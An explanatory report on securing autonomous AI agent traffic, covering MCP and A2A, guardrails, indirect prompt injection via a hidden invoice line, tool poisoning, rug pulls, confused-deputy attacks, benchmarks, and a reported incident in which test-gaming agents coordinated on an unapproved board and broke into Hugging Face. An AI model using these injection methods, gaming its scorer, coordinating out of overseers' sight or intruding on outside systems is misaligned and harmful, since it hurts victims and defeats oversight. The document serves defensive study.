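# Monitoring and guarding the traffic of autonomous AI agents

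## What is agent traffic, and why do chat safeguards miss most of it?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and receiving the result. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. On its own it can only produce text, but when connected to other software it can search a mailbox, change a database or pay a bill. Agent traffic is all the messages and actions that pass between an agent and its tools, data sources, outside services and other agents, and most of it never appears in a chat window.

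Chatbot safeguards were built for models without tools. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. The operator can check what the user types and what the model answers, which covers nearly everything. If a bad answer gets through, a person still has to act on it before anything happens. An agent carries out the steps itself, so no person comes between its output and the action unless the operator adds one.

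### The loop, the tools and the protocols

An ordinary program called the harness carries out the model's actions and returns the results. To open a file, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function to run and gives the values to pass to it. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, describes the same division of work, in which the model proposes an operation and application code performs the accepted call. The harness can also refuse a call.

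Many tools live outside the harness, on tool servers, which are programs that run tools for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to these servers. The two main requests are tools/list and tools/call. When the agent's side sends tools/list, the server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and a list of the inputs it expects. The agent's side then sends tools/call to run one of the tools. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tools, the agent's side calls get_weather with New York as the location, and the server returns a short text giving the temperature and sky conditions. Errors also come back as text, so that the model can correct itself and retry.

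The MCP specification describes these tools as "model-controlled", which means the model can find and call them without a person picking each one. Under the specification, a human "should" always be able to deny a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. MCP also leaves the design of the user interface to whoever builds the application, so a harness that never asks anyone for permission can still conform.

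Agents also hand work to other agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different makers find and message each other. Google published it in April 2025, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects. An Agent Card is a file that lists who an agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A Message carries text, files or structured data. A Task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or waiting for input. An Artifact is the task's output.

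In A2A, one agent delegates a job to another by sending a request called SendMessage. By default, the reply comes only when the second agent has finished or needs something. A2A treats the second agent as opaque, so the caller has no access to its tools, memory, model or plan. As Ghumare points out, the second agent will often call MCP servers of its own to do the work. The first agent's operator can't see those calls.

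### An invoice in sixteen messages

In an invented example, a clerk in an accounts department asks an agent to pay this week's invoice from a paper supplier. The agent searches the mail for the invoice, opens the attachment and looks up the matching order. It then asks the supplier's agent to confirm the bank details. The supplier's agent makes two tool calls, one to find the customer's account and one to read the bank details on file. After receiving the confirmation, the first agent schedules the payment and tells the clerk that the money will go out on Friday.

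Each tool call counts as two messages, a request and a result. The job comes to sixteen messages, not counting calls to the models.

| Exchange | Messages | Within reach of a chat filter | Within reach of the clerk's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk and agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agent and its four tools | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Agent and the supplier's agent | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Supplier's agent and its two tools | 4 | 0 | 0 |
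| Total | 16 | 2 | 12 |

A chat filter checks only two of the sixteen messages, the clerk's request and the agent's closing report. These are the least informative, because they would read the same if the payment had gone to a thief. Even by checking everything its own systems send and receive, the clerk's company can inspect only twelve.

Sixteen is also a low count. Asking a tool server for its list of tools would add two messages per server, and fetching the supplier agent's card would add another two. The count also leaves out calls to the model. The harness passes the accumulated text to the model before every step, so a filter on those calls would cover the mail, the attachment and the proposed payment as well as the chat. However, it would still check only text, which is also a limitation.

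A guardrail is any check that can block or change an input, an output or an action while the system runs. The chat filter is one, and the invoice job could use others. A guard model is an AI model that serves as a guardrail by judging the text or actions of another model. Here it might compare the clerk's request with the proposed payment and decide whether they match. A policy engine is a program that allows or denies each action by written rules, without using a model. It might refuse any payment above £5,000, or any payment to an account missing from the supplier register.

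Companies can route the traffic through a gateway, an intermediary that checks and logs what passes. The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, makes this easier. Requests over the web now carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, which are labels outside the message itself. Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that gateway builders use these headers to authorise calls without opening the message. A gateway could use the tool's name to block every call to the payment tool. Checking the amount or the account number takes more work because they are normally inside the message. The company can also keep a trace, a linked record of every step from the clerk's request to the scheduled payment.

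### Why oversight has to move

A better chat filter would not close this gap, because the other fourteen messages differ from chat in ways that matter for supervision. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Several of its scenarios are similar to the invoice case.

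One difference is volume and speed. A chat moves at the pace of a person, who reads each reply before writing the next message. An agent's loop doesn't wait for a person, and the agencies warn that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them, so that malicious behaviour or errors go unnoticed. They describe a small flaw in the coordination of several agents that makes them replan repeatedly, until the extra tool calls and messages strain the whole system. The obvious remedy, asking a human to confirm every step, scales badly. With four tool calls per invoice, a clerk who settles sixty invoices a day would face 240 confirmation prompts and probably wouldn't read many of them.

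People also write very little of the text in agent traffic. In the invoice job, the clerk typed one of the sixteen messages. Software produced the other fifteen, some of which include text from outsiders, such as the supplier's email and the attached invoice. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such content, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. A filter on what the clerk types cannot catch this. Attackers can also use tool servers. According to the agencies, a tool can return more or less arbitrary instructions to the model. Models also choose tools more often when their descriptions are persuasive. The MCP specification requires clients to distrust a server's descriptions of its tools' behaviour unless they trust the server.

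Agents also differ from chat systems in what their output does. In a separate text, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) contrasts agents, which carry out actions over time, with chat systems, which provide advice or outputs. A chat filter judges whether words are harmful to read. The call that schedules the payment contains a name, an amount, a date and an account number, none of which would harm a reader. Whether the call does damage depends on who owns the account, which can't be determined from the call alone. A guardrail has to check the account number against information outside the call before the bank acts on it. Flagging a bad answer after the fact is tolerable in a chat, but with a payment the money may already have left.

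A sequence of steps can also cause harm even when each step looks harmless. Suppose the clerk asks for a payment to be scheduled, and the agent searches the mail, opens an attachment and uses the account number it finds there, which differs from the one in the order record. No single message is wrong, so the fault only shows when somebody compares the number in the payment call with the order record. That check is the same whether a fraudster planted the number or the agent took a step that nobody had asked for. The agencies list this kind of chaining among the behavioural risks, since agents may combine tools in sequences that nobody anticipated and turn a minor error into a major one.

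The latest version of MCP gives a server little help in spotting such a chain. The maintainers dropped sessions from the protocol in July, so each request is now independent, and a server cannot rely on the connection to relate one tool call to the next. If a server needs continuity, for example to maintain a shopping basket, it gives the model an identifier, which the model sends back with the next call. Developers had good reasons for wanting the change, namely reliability and scale, but anyone who wants to judge a whole sequence now has to link the steps by other means.

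The last difference is that agents act with borrowed authority. Delegation means passing a task, and some authority to do it, from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. The invoice agent pays with permissions that the company gave it, so the payment system receives a valid request from a valid caller. In the agencies' closest scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action came from a trusted identity. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for this pattern, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted party with many rights to act for them.

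Another of the agencies' scenarios involves no break-in. A company lets an agent install security patches and gives it write access across the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider had no authority to order the deletion.

### How much of this traffic is there?

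Tool calls inside a company leave no public record, and most published numbers on agent traffic come from firms with something to sell. Based on those numbers, the traffic appears to be growing rapidly from a small base, though the figures fluctuate a lot.

The MCP project counts close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits. Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so this is a better measure of developers' interest than of use. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software and endorsed the July release, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its product each month. This figure is more telling because it counts work that agents did, though it comes from one vendor with a technical clientele. For A2A, the available figure is the number of organisations that support it. The Linux Foundation, which hosted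 the protocol at the time, counted over 150 in April 2026, up from a little over 50 a year earlier, but a company can support a protocol without running much traffic through it.

Agent traffic on the open web has had more attention. HUMAN Security sells what it calls a "trust layer", a service that distinguishes useful agents from malicious ones. For *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), the company analysed more than a quadrillion interactions on its own platform. AI-driven traffic of all kinds grew 187% during 2025. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851%, or nearly eightyfold (Fortune, 2026).

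This growth started from a tiny base, however. In an interview for MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, HUMAN's chief executive said agents made up about 2% of observed traffic. If that share and the growth figure describe the same traffic, agents made up a few hundredths of one per cent a year earlier. Crawlers that collect training data for AI models still accounted for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

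Growth has not been steady either. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), a monthly bulletin, recorded a rise of 14.8% in June and a decline in July. Akamai, which sells content delivery and web security, found that agent traffic fell in nearly every industry after the shopping week of late November 2025. But the twenty Akamai customers with the most AI bot traffic received 203 million more requests a day from other AI bots.

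The year's most quoted number, Cloudflare's count of bot requests, is weaker evidence than it looks. In June 2026 Matthew Prince, chief executive of the web infrastructure company, announced that bots had overtaken people online. Bots made 57.5% of requests for web content, according to The Indian Express' *Do AI bots now outnumber humans online?* (2026). Prince credited agents with the shift, which he had expected in 2027, but called the data "a bit messy". The count includes every bot, even search crawlers and malicious scripts, and it measures requests, which greatly understate the time people spend online. HUMAN's 2% gives little support to the idea that agents make up most bot traffic. Cloudflare also has a stake in the claim. Prince used the announcement to push publishers towards deals in which AI companies pay for each crawl, as Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026)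 noted.

Web traffic figures are a poor measure of agent traffic as a whole. In the invoice job, only the two messages between the companies' agents need to cross the public internet. The mail search, order lookup and payment call could stay on internal systems, where neither Cloudflare nor HUMAN would count them.

### Is this more than ordinary security for programs?

A security engineer could object that little of this is new. For decades, companies have let programs move money unattended through service accounts, which are logins that belong to a program instead of a person. They give each account only the permissions it needs, change its keys, log its actions and require a second approval for large sums. On this view, the invoice agent is one more program and needs only the safeguards that a payroll script needs.

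The Five Eyes agencies largely agree. They advise organisations to handle AI security inside their existing cyber security frameworks, because they consider AI systems "fundamentally IT systems". Their appendix of measures to take before bringing in agents lists steps familiar to anyone who has secured a server: strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when the job ends, isolated environments, rate limits and a rehearsed incident plan. All of these also apply to agents, and some work however badly the model behaves. If the invoice agent's login can pay only the accounts on a supplier register that the agent cannot edit, a false account number in an attachment cannot redirect the money.

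The assumption that somebody knows in advance what a program will do does not carry over to agents. A payroll script repeats the same steps every month because a programmer wrote them down, and a colleague could review them. Its owner can limit its permissions to what those steps require, and any departure from routine is suspicious. An agent chooses its steps during the run, and even identical prompts can lead to different actions, as the agencies note. Its permissions therefore have to cover whatever it might reasonably need, and an unusual step is weaker evidence of trouble. Checking permissions only at start-up is also less effective, because an attacker can exploit an approval that made sense before the agent changed course.

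An agent also handles outside text differently from the payroll script, which treats a document as data. Older software has injection flaws too, but programmers can usually fix them by keeping commands and data in separate channels, whereas a language model reads both in one stream.

In some respects the agent is more like an employee, who also decides what to do next, reads mail from strangers and can fall for a forged invoice. But an employee works slowly enough for a supervisor to follow, may balk at a strange request, and has a job to lose. The agencies write that governance mechanisms "designed for human actors do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. That hedged sentence is about governance in general and comes with no examples, so it doesn't establish that controls made for people fail on agents. The agencies' scenarios add some detail. In one, several agents approve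 payments or update records together, and the logs are too scattered to show which agent or design choice caused an error. A company that relies on asking the responsible employee what happened could not do that here.

For now, the agencies advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, not just its inputs and outputs. Read strictly, this rules out the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not a low-risk task. But the same guidance leaves room for high-impact actions with prior human approval, so the agent could be used if the clerk approved the call that schedules the payment.

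## How can an outsider misuse the link between an agent and its tools?

Asking the clerk to approve each payment helps only if the payment on the screen is the one the clerk meant to make. An outsider can change the payment before it appears there, without breaking into the clerk's company, by planting text in something the agent reads or by tampering with a tool the agent uses.

### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

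A language model reads its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence includes the operator's standing orders, the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the text of the invoice. Markers show where each part begins, but these are tokens too, and nothing inside the model forces it to respect them. Developers train models to give more weight to the operator and the user than to text returned by a tool. This training helps but doesn't guarantee that the model will do so, and unfamiliar phrasing or layout can get past it.

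Injection flaws in older software can be fixed by sending data through a separate channel from instructions. Current language models have no channel whose contents they are guaranteed never to treat as instructions, and it's hard to see how one would work, because the model has to interpret the data to be useful.

The wording of an instruction also doesn't show whether it is an attack. An honest invoice contains instructions to pay a certain amount to a certain account by a certain date, and the clerk wants the agent to act on them. They differ from an attack in who wrote them and whether that person had any right to decide these things, and the text alone can't establish either.

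### A hidden line in the invoice

Suppose a fraudster copies one of the paper supplier's real invoices and adds a notice, in white text on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks and has a new account number. The fraudster then emails the invoice from an address that looks like the supplier's. No person will see the notice, which is meant for the software that processes the invoice.

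The agent searches the mail, finds the message and opens the attachment with a tool that extracts text. Such tools often ignore colour, so the model receives the hidden line along with the rest of the page. If the clerk opened the same file, it would look like any other invoice. The agent then looks up the order and finds the old account number. The model now has two account numbers and a plausible reason for the difference.

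The agent is next supposed to confirm the bank details with the supplier's agent, and an honest answer would expose the fraud. But the hidden text can also target this check, for instance by describing it as already done. If the model accepts this, the check never happens. The agent then schedules the payment with the thief's account number in an otherwise normal call and tells the clerk that the money will go out on Friday.

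Besides the mismatch with the order record, a defender can see from the trace that the account number came from an attachment and that the run lacks a step that other runs had. Comparing the extracted text with what a person would see on the page can reveal a hidden line, though a fraudster may print the false number in plain view instead. The clerk's approval helps if the prompt shows the new account number beside the one in the supplier register. If the prompt showed only the supplier's name and the amount, the clerk would probably say yes.

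### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An attacker can divert a payment only if the agent has a payment tool, but can steal information without one. Without its payment tool, the invoice agent could still search the company's mailbox, read attachments from strangers and send messages to outsiders. An attacker could hide an instruction in an attachment telling the agent to look up the company's contracts and send them to an address the attacker chose.

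In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Each is ordinary alone, and most useful agents have all three. Removing any one of them stops the theft. An attacker can't reach an agent that reads no outside content. If the agent can't send data out, it can still read a hidden instruction and the contracts, but it can't pass the contracts to the attacker.

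The route by which data leaves is usually the hardest to close, because many of an agent's actions send data somewhere. An agent can send data out in the address of a web page it loads or in a message to the supplier's agent. Every tool call also passes its values to whoever runs the tool server, which is why the Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing those values to the user before the call is sent.

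A single login can give an agent access to private data, a way to publish it, and exposure to untrusted content. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a security analysis that the US National Security Agency published in May 2026, describes such a case with the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Users gave the server's tools blanket permission to act for them in both private and public repositories (project folders). Malicious or compromised tools could therefore read code from a private repository and publish it in a public one without the user noticing. The same login also exposed the agent to untrusted content, because strangers can post to many public repositories.

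The combination is a test for leaks and doesn't cover other attacks. The diverted payment required only untrusted content and a tool that could do damage, not private data. An outsider could misuse an agent that can delete files in the same way.

### How often do injections succeed?

The cases the NSA describes show that an attack can work, but the agency gives no success rates. Measuring those rates requires a repeatable test, and researchers commonly use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates four workplaces (an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank) with 74 tools between them. The benchmark gives agents 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill from a file. It also sets attacker's goals for each workplace, such as sending money to the attacker's account, and plants the attack text in the data that the tools return.

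The test cases are all the possible pairs of a task and an attacker's goal within the same simulated workplace. The bank has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 test cases, and the four workplaces together have 629. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the workplace, for example whether a transfer to the attacker exists, so no second model has to judge the result.

AgentDojo measures the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share it completes under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The benchmark includes the first two because an agent that refuses to do anything would have a perfect security score. Researchers also use it to compare defences.

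AgentDojo has limits as a benchmark. Its attack text arrives in tool results, so a good score is weak evidence of resistance to poisoned tool descriptions. Its original attacks have been public since 2024, and a model can do well against familiar attacks but badly against new ones. Debenedetti and colleagues built it so that others could add tasks and attacks that adapt to a defence, and results from adaptive attacks are stronger evidence than results from the original set.

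AI developers also publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. Those percentages are easy to misread, mostly because an attacker's chance of success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, ten attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance and a hundred give 63%. A fraudster can email a hundred invoices at almost no cost. Real attempts aren't independent. Sending the same text again may fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts.

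The rate depends on the setting as well, so a rate for an agent that edits code in a closed environment doesn't carry over to one that browses the web or reads a public mailbox. It also depends on whether the testers attacked the bare model or the product with its filters and approval prompts switched on. Two rates are comparable only if all these conditions match.

### Attacks from the tool side

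In the attacks described so far, the tools worked as intended and only the data was malicious. A tool server can also be the source of an attack, which is easiest to start in the tool's description.

Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model in a tool's description. The harness normally gives the model the descriptions of all available tools so that it can choose among them, so a poisoned description can influence a run even if the agent never calls that tool. The NSA recounts how researchers demonstrated this with WhatsApp, the messaging application. An agent was connected to two servers, a trusted one that handled WhatsApp messages and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing message data from the trusted server without notifying the user or asking for approval. The attack did not require breaking into the trusted server, because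 the agent already had access to it.

A person who reviews tools before connecting them can often recognise a poisoned description. A legitimate description covers what the tool does and what inputs it needs. It does not need to mention other tools, ask for data unrelated to the tool's job, or discourage the model from informing the user. For example, a currency converter with a field for the text of recent emails is suspicious. Reviewers need to read the full text sent to the model, which may be longer than what the application displays.

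Review at installation isn't enough, though. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the server presented a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a malicious one after its second use. Security researchers call this a rug pull. The NSA warns that servers users already trust can often change their capabilities or their access to data without fresh approval, and that users are rarely told. A defender can store a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. This catches a changed description but not new code behind an unchanged one, and the company can't see the code on a remote server.

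An attacker can take over an honest server, and old servers are easier targets because nobody repairs them. The MCP project has archived many popular servers that no longer have active maintainers, including some that work with files, databases and web browsers. Whoever controls a server receives the values in every call to it and writes every result, so they can quietly copy the data, falsify an answer, or add instructions to a result. The current version of MCP also lets a server respond to a call by requesting more information. The specification's example is a form that requests the user's GitHub name. Warning signs include questions unrelated to the task, results containing text unrelated to the tool's function, and connections from the server to unfamiliar addresses.

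Attackers can also exploit names. Two servers may each offer a tool called "search", and the agent's side must decide which one a call refers to. According to the NSA, some harnesses automatically look up tool names in public registries, and attackers have tricked them into loading hostile code under a familiar name. The MCP specification recommends putting a server identifier in front of each tool name. It warns against using the server's own name, which may not be unique.

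### The confused deputy

All of these attacks make the agent a confused deputy, which uses its own authority on an outsider's behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described this pattern in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that also held billing records. A user who had no right to change those records told the compiler to save its output to the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, because the system could not determine whose permission should apply.

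Checking the invoice agent's permissions doesn't help because, like the compiler, the agent is allowed to do what it was tricked into doing. A useful check would trace where the request came from. In the fraudulent run, the choice of payee came from an attachment.

MCP has a second version of the problem, in which the deputy is a tool server. Some servers connect their users' applications to another company's service, such as a mail provider, and use one fixed identity there for all of those applications. An attacker who steals an authorisation code can then obtain access that the user never agreed to. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered application before it forwards anything. It also forbids a server from passing a credential it received from the agent's side to another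 service.

A confused deputy's log entries look legitimate, so a defender is more likely to catch the misuse by looking for actions that don't fit the task, such as a payment with no matching order or a tool call that reads records from a project the user didn't mention.

### What the NSA found in MCP

The NSA wrote its analysis for organisations that want to use MCP with sensitive data. It compares MCP to early web protocols, which also spread faster than their security developed. It lists its concerns about design, implementation and practice under one heading, but most are easy to sort into those three categories.

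Some weaknesses are in the protocol itself. MCP doesn't define how to tie a session to an identity, and it has no way to exchange role-based permissions, such as a rule that one caller may read records and another may delete them. Messages aren't signed, so the protocol can't detect whether someone has altered one, and it relies on the underlying connection for encryption. Whoever builds the software decides what the audit logs contain. The NSA quotes an admission in MCP's own documentation that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles".

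Other faults come from how people build and install servers. Many implementations lack authentication, and many that have it do not separate permission to read from permission to delete. Some keep no useful logs. Developers set up a simple server, perhaps for weather reports, and later connect it to sensitive data without reviewing its restrictions. In one case, tools executed values from malformed messages without checking them, which let attackers run their own commands through a legitimate interface.

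The clearest example of an ordinary bug is in MCP Inspector, a program for testing tool servers during development. It accepted input without verifying it, so a crafted message could make it run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-49596, in version 0.14.1. The attack didn't depend on misleading a language model, which makes the flaw much easier to repair than the one in the WhatsApp case.

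The NSA recommends that organisations choose servers that are still maintained, audit the code before installation, and run servers locally where they can. They should also separate tools by the sensitivity of the data, so that a weather tool handling public data never shares a zone with financial records. A filtering proxy should restrict which outside addresses the tools can reach, which makes it harder to send stolen data out.

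While the system runs, each tool should work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to what the tool needs. Servers should check the values in every call against a fixed format, an expected range and the context. Only the context check would catch the fraudulent payment, which has a normal format and amount. The agency also wants organisations to treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next step. It suggests several filters, including a scan for forbidden keywords, which seems the weakest of its suggestions because an attacker can rephrase.

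Signatures and expiry times on messages would stop somebody from altering or replaying a message in transit. They would not stop the hidden line, because the mail server would sign a poisoned attachment just as it signs a clean one. The remaining measures are routine ones, such as logging every call with its exact values and the identities involved, keeping an inventory of servers, installing patches, and scanning the company's network for unapproved servers.

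### What the current specification requires

The NSA worked from the November 2025 version of the protocol, which the July 2026 version has since replaced. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the new version drops sessions and stops servers from sending unprompted requests to the agent's side. A server can now ask for more information only in reply to a call. Akamai says the new version eliminates unsolicited prompts from servers and, at the protocol level, session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over somebody else's session.

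Most of the attacks above survive the change. The table sorts the relevant rules of the July version by whether they bind.

| Weakness | Binding rule | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading tool information | The agent's side must distrust annotations from untrusted servers | Reviewing the free-text description is left open |
| Tools that change | The tool list must not vary by connection or as a side effect of other requests | Notice of changes is recommended; renewed approval is left open |
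| Harmful results | Servers must sanitise outputs | Checking results before the model reads them is recommended |
| Data leaving in a call | Servers must validate inputs | Showing inputs to the user and asking for confirmation are recommended |
| Tools with the same name | None | Unique names and prefixes are recommended |
| Unknown callers | Servers must have access controls | The standard authorisation scheme is optional |
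| Missing records | None | Logging tool use is recommended |

The binding rules apply mostly to servers. That makes sense when a server's builders are honest but careless. Malicious builders, however, will ignore the rules, and then the only defence is on the agent's side, where nearly everything is a recommendation. For example, the WhatsApp server switched descriptions after its second use. This would probably break the July rule about side effects, but the rule would hardly have deterred the server's makers.

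The rule on annotations also doesn't cover a tool's free-text description, a separate field where tool poisoning happens. Annotations are a few hints with fixed meanings, for instance that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy some. Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses on its blog that these hints are not guaranteed to be accurate.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A server that adopts it must reject credentials issued for a different server, and the service that issues credentials to public applications must replace the long-lived ones as they are used. Because of this replacement requirement, the NSA's complaint that MCP mandates nothing about the lifecycle of credentials is too broad for the current version.

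One defence of MCP's many optional rules is that the protocol has to fit both a hobbyist's calendar tool and a bank's payment system, and rules strict enough for the bank would shut out the hobbyist. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) counts this optionality as a danger in itself. It describes a small core of unconditional requirements surrounded by optional and conditional clauses, and treats the clauses that implementers skip as openings for attack. Even if the optionality is justified, it can still be dangerous, so an operator can't assume much about a product's security just because it conforms to MCP, and has to ask which recommendations the product follows.

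The July version also creates new risks, one of which comes from the identifiers that servers now use instead of sessions. Under the specification, servers should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier it sends. If a server has no login, anyone who obtains the identifier can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire. Long-running tasks create another risk because an attacker can start a job that needs a lot of computing with one small request and then disconnect, as a security specialist explained to SecurityWeek. Enough such jobs would exhaust the server. The maintainers plan to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog, so operators will have to close these gaps themselves for some time.

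### A cross-check against the OWASP list

A list of weaknesses drawn from one protocol could easily miss others. In December 2025, OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers agents of every kind. More than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed, according to OWASP (2025). The ranking therefore reflects expert opinion, some of it from firms that sell security products, and doesn't measure how often each risk occurs.

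Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, reproduces the ten headings. Six have a counterpart above. Agent Goal Hijack covers the hidden line, and Tool Misuse covers the resulting payment. Identity and Privilege Abuse covers the confused deputy, and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities covers poisoned and compromised tool servers. Unexpected Code Execution covers the flaw in MCP Inspector. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation would cover a clerk who approves a payment because the agent's summary looks right.

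Memory and Context Poisoning can carry an attack into later runs. If the invoice agent keeps notes on suppliers, it may save the thief's account number there. Next month it would pay the thief again, even from a genuine invoice with no hidden line. Deleting the fraudulent email wouldn't prevent this, so a defender would also have to search the agent's stored notes. Two more headings, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication and Cascading Failures, concern faults that pass between agents or systems.

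The list doesn't separate attacks from accidents. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse can result from poisoned inputs, an ambiguous request or excessive permissions, and agents can leak or escalate their access unintentionally. A wrong payment looks the same in the bank's records either way, but the remedies differ, since filtering attachments won't stop an agent from misreading the clerk. An agent can also take a harmful step that neither the clerk nor any attacker asked for, and the tenth heading, Rogue Agents, comes closest to that case.

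## What have agents done on real systems without being told to?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its production servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company didn't know which model the agents ran on, and that it reported the intrusion to law enforcement as it would any other attack. Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

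For Hugging Face, this was an outside attack, and ordinary intrusion detection caught it. OpenAI had no outside attacker to look for, because the incident began with agents working on their assigned tasks. A filter for forged invoices or poisoned tool descriptions would not have helped.

Two reports published on 26 August reconstruct the events. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the findings from six days at OpenAI's offices, where the three researchers had access to about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

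### A test with unsolvable tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a target program with a known flaw and hides a "flag", a piece of data the agent must retrieve to prove it got in. Agents were told they could use only that flaw and that any other route would fail. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. It had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, to measure the most the models could do.

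About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

Many of the tasks probably had no solution. In OpenAI's own runs, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to join the discussion the longer they were allowed to work. An agent with an unsolvable task and a long time to work rarely gave up, and it kept looking for a solution in ways that had less and less to do with the task.

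### From a message board to Hugging Face

All the agents installed software from the same internal package store. On 8 July some of them found they could use it to leave messages for each other, and one started what became the main message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

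The agents got in by combining software flaws at both companies with login details that people had left exposed on the web. On the morning of 11 July, one of them obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. Within about two days, agents had run commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production system, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform.

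According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets. Their names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test.

The agents also took over a test environment that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and used it to relay their traffic. They stored files in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI doesn't name.

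Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Most of them, including the main coordinators, had already stopped together at around 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some external process killed them, but they don't know which.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI calls the attack a case of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. In its account, the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were instead looking for clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents could already calculate the flag for any task, so they didn't need the solutions. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

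To test this reading, the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. When they assigned each agent one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence favours their reading over OpenAI's, but not strongly.

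The agents were trying to defeat a check on how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag, so the agents didn't need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

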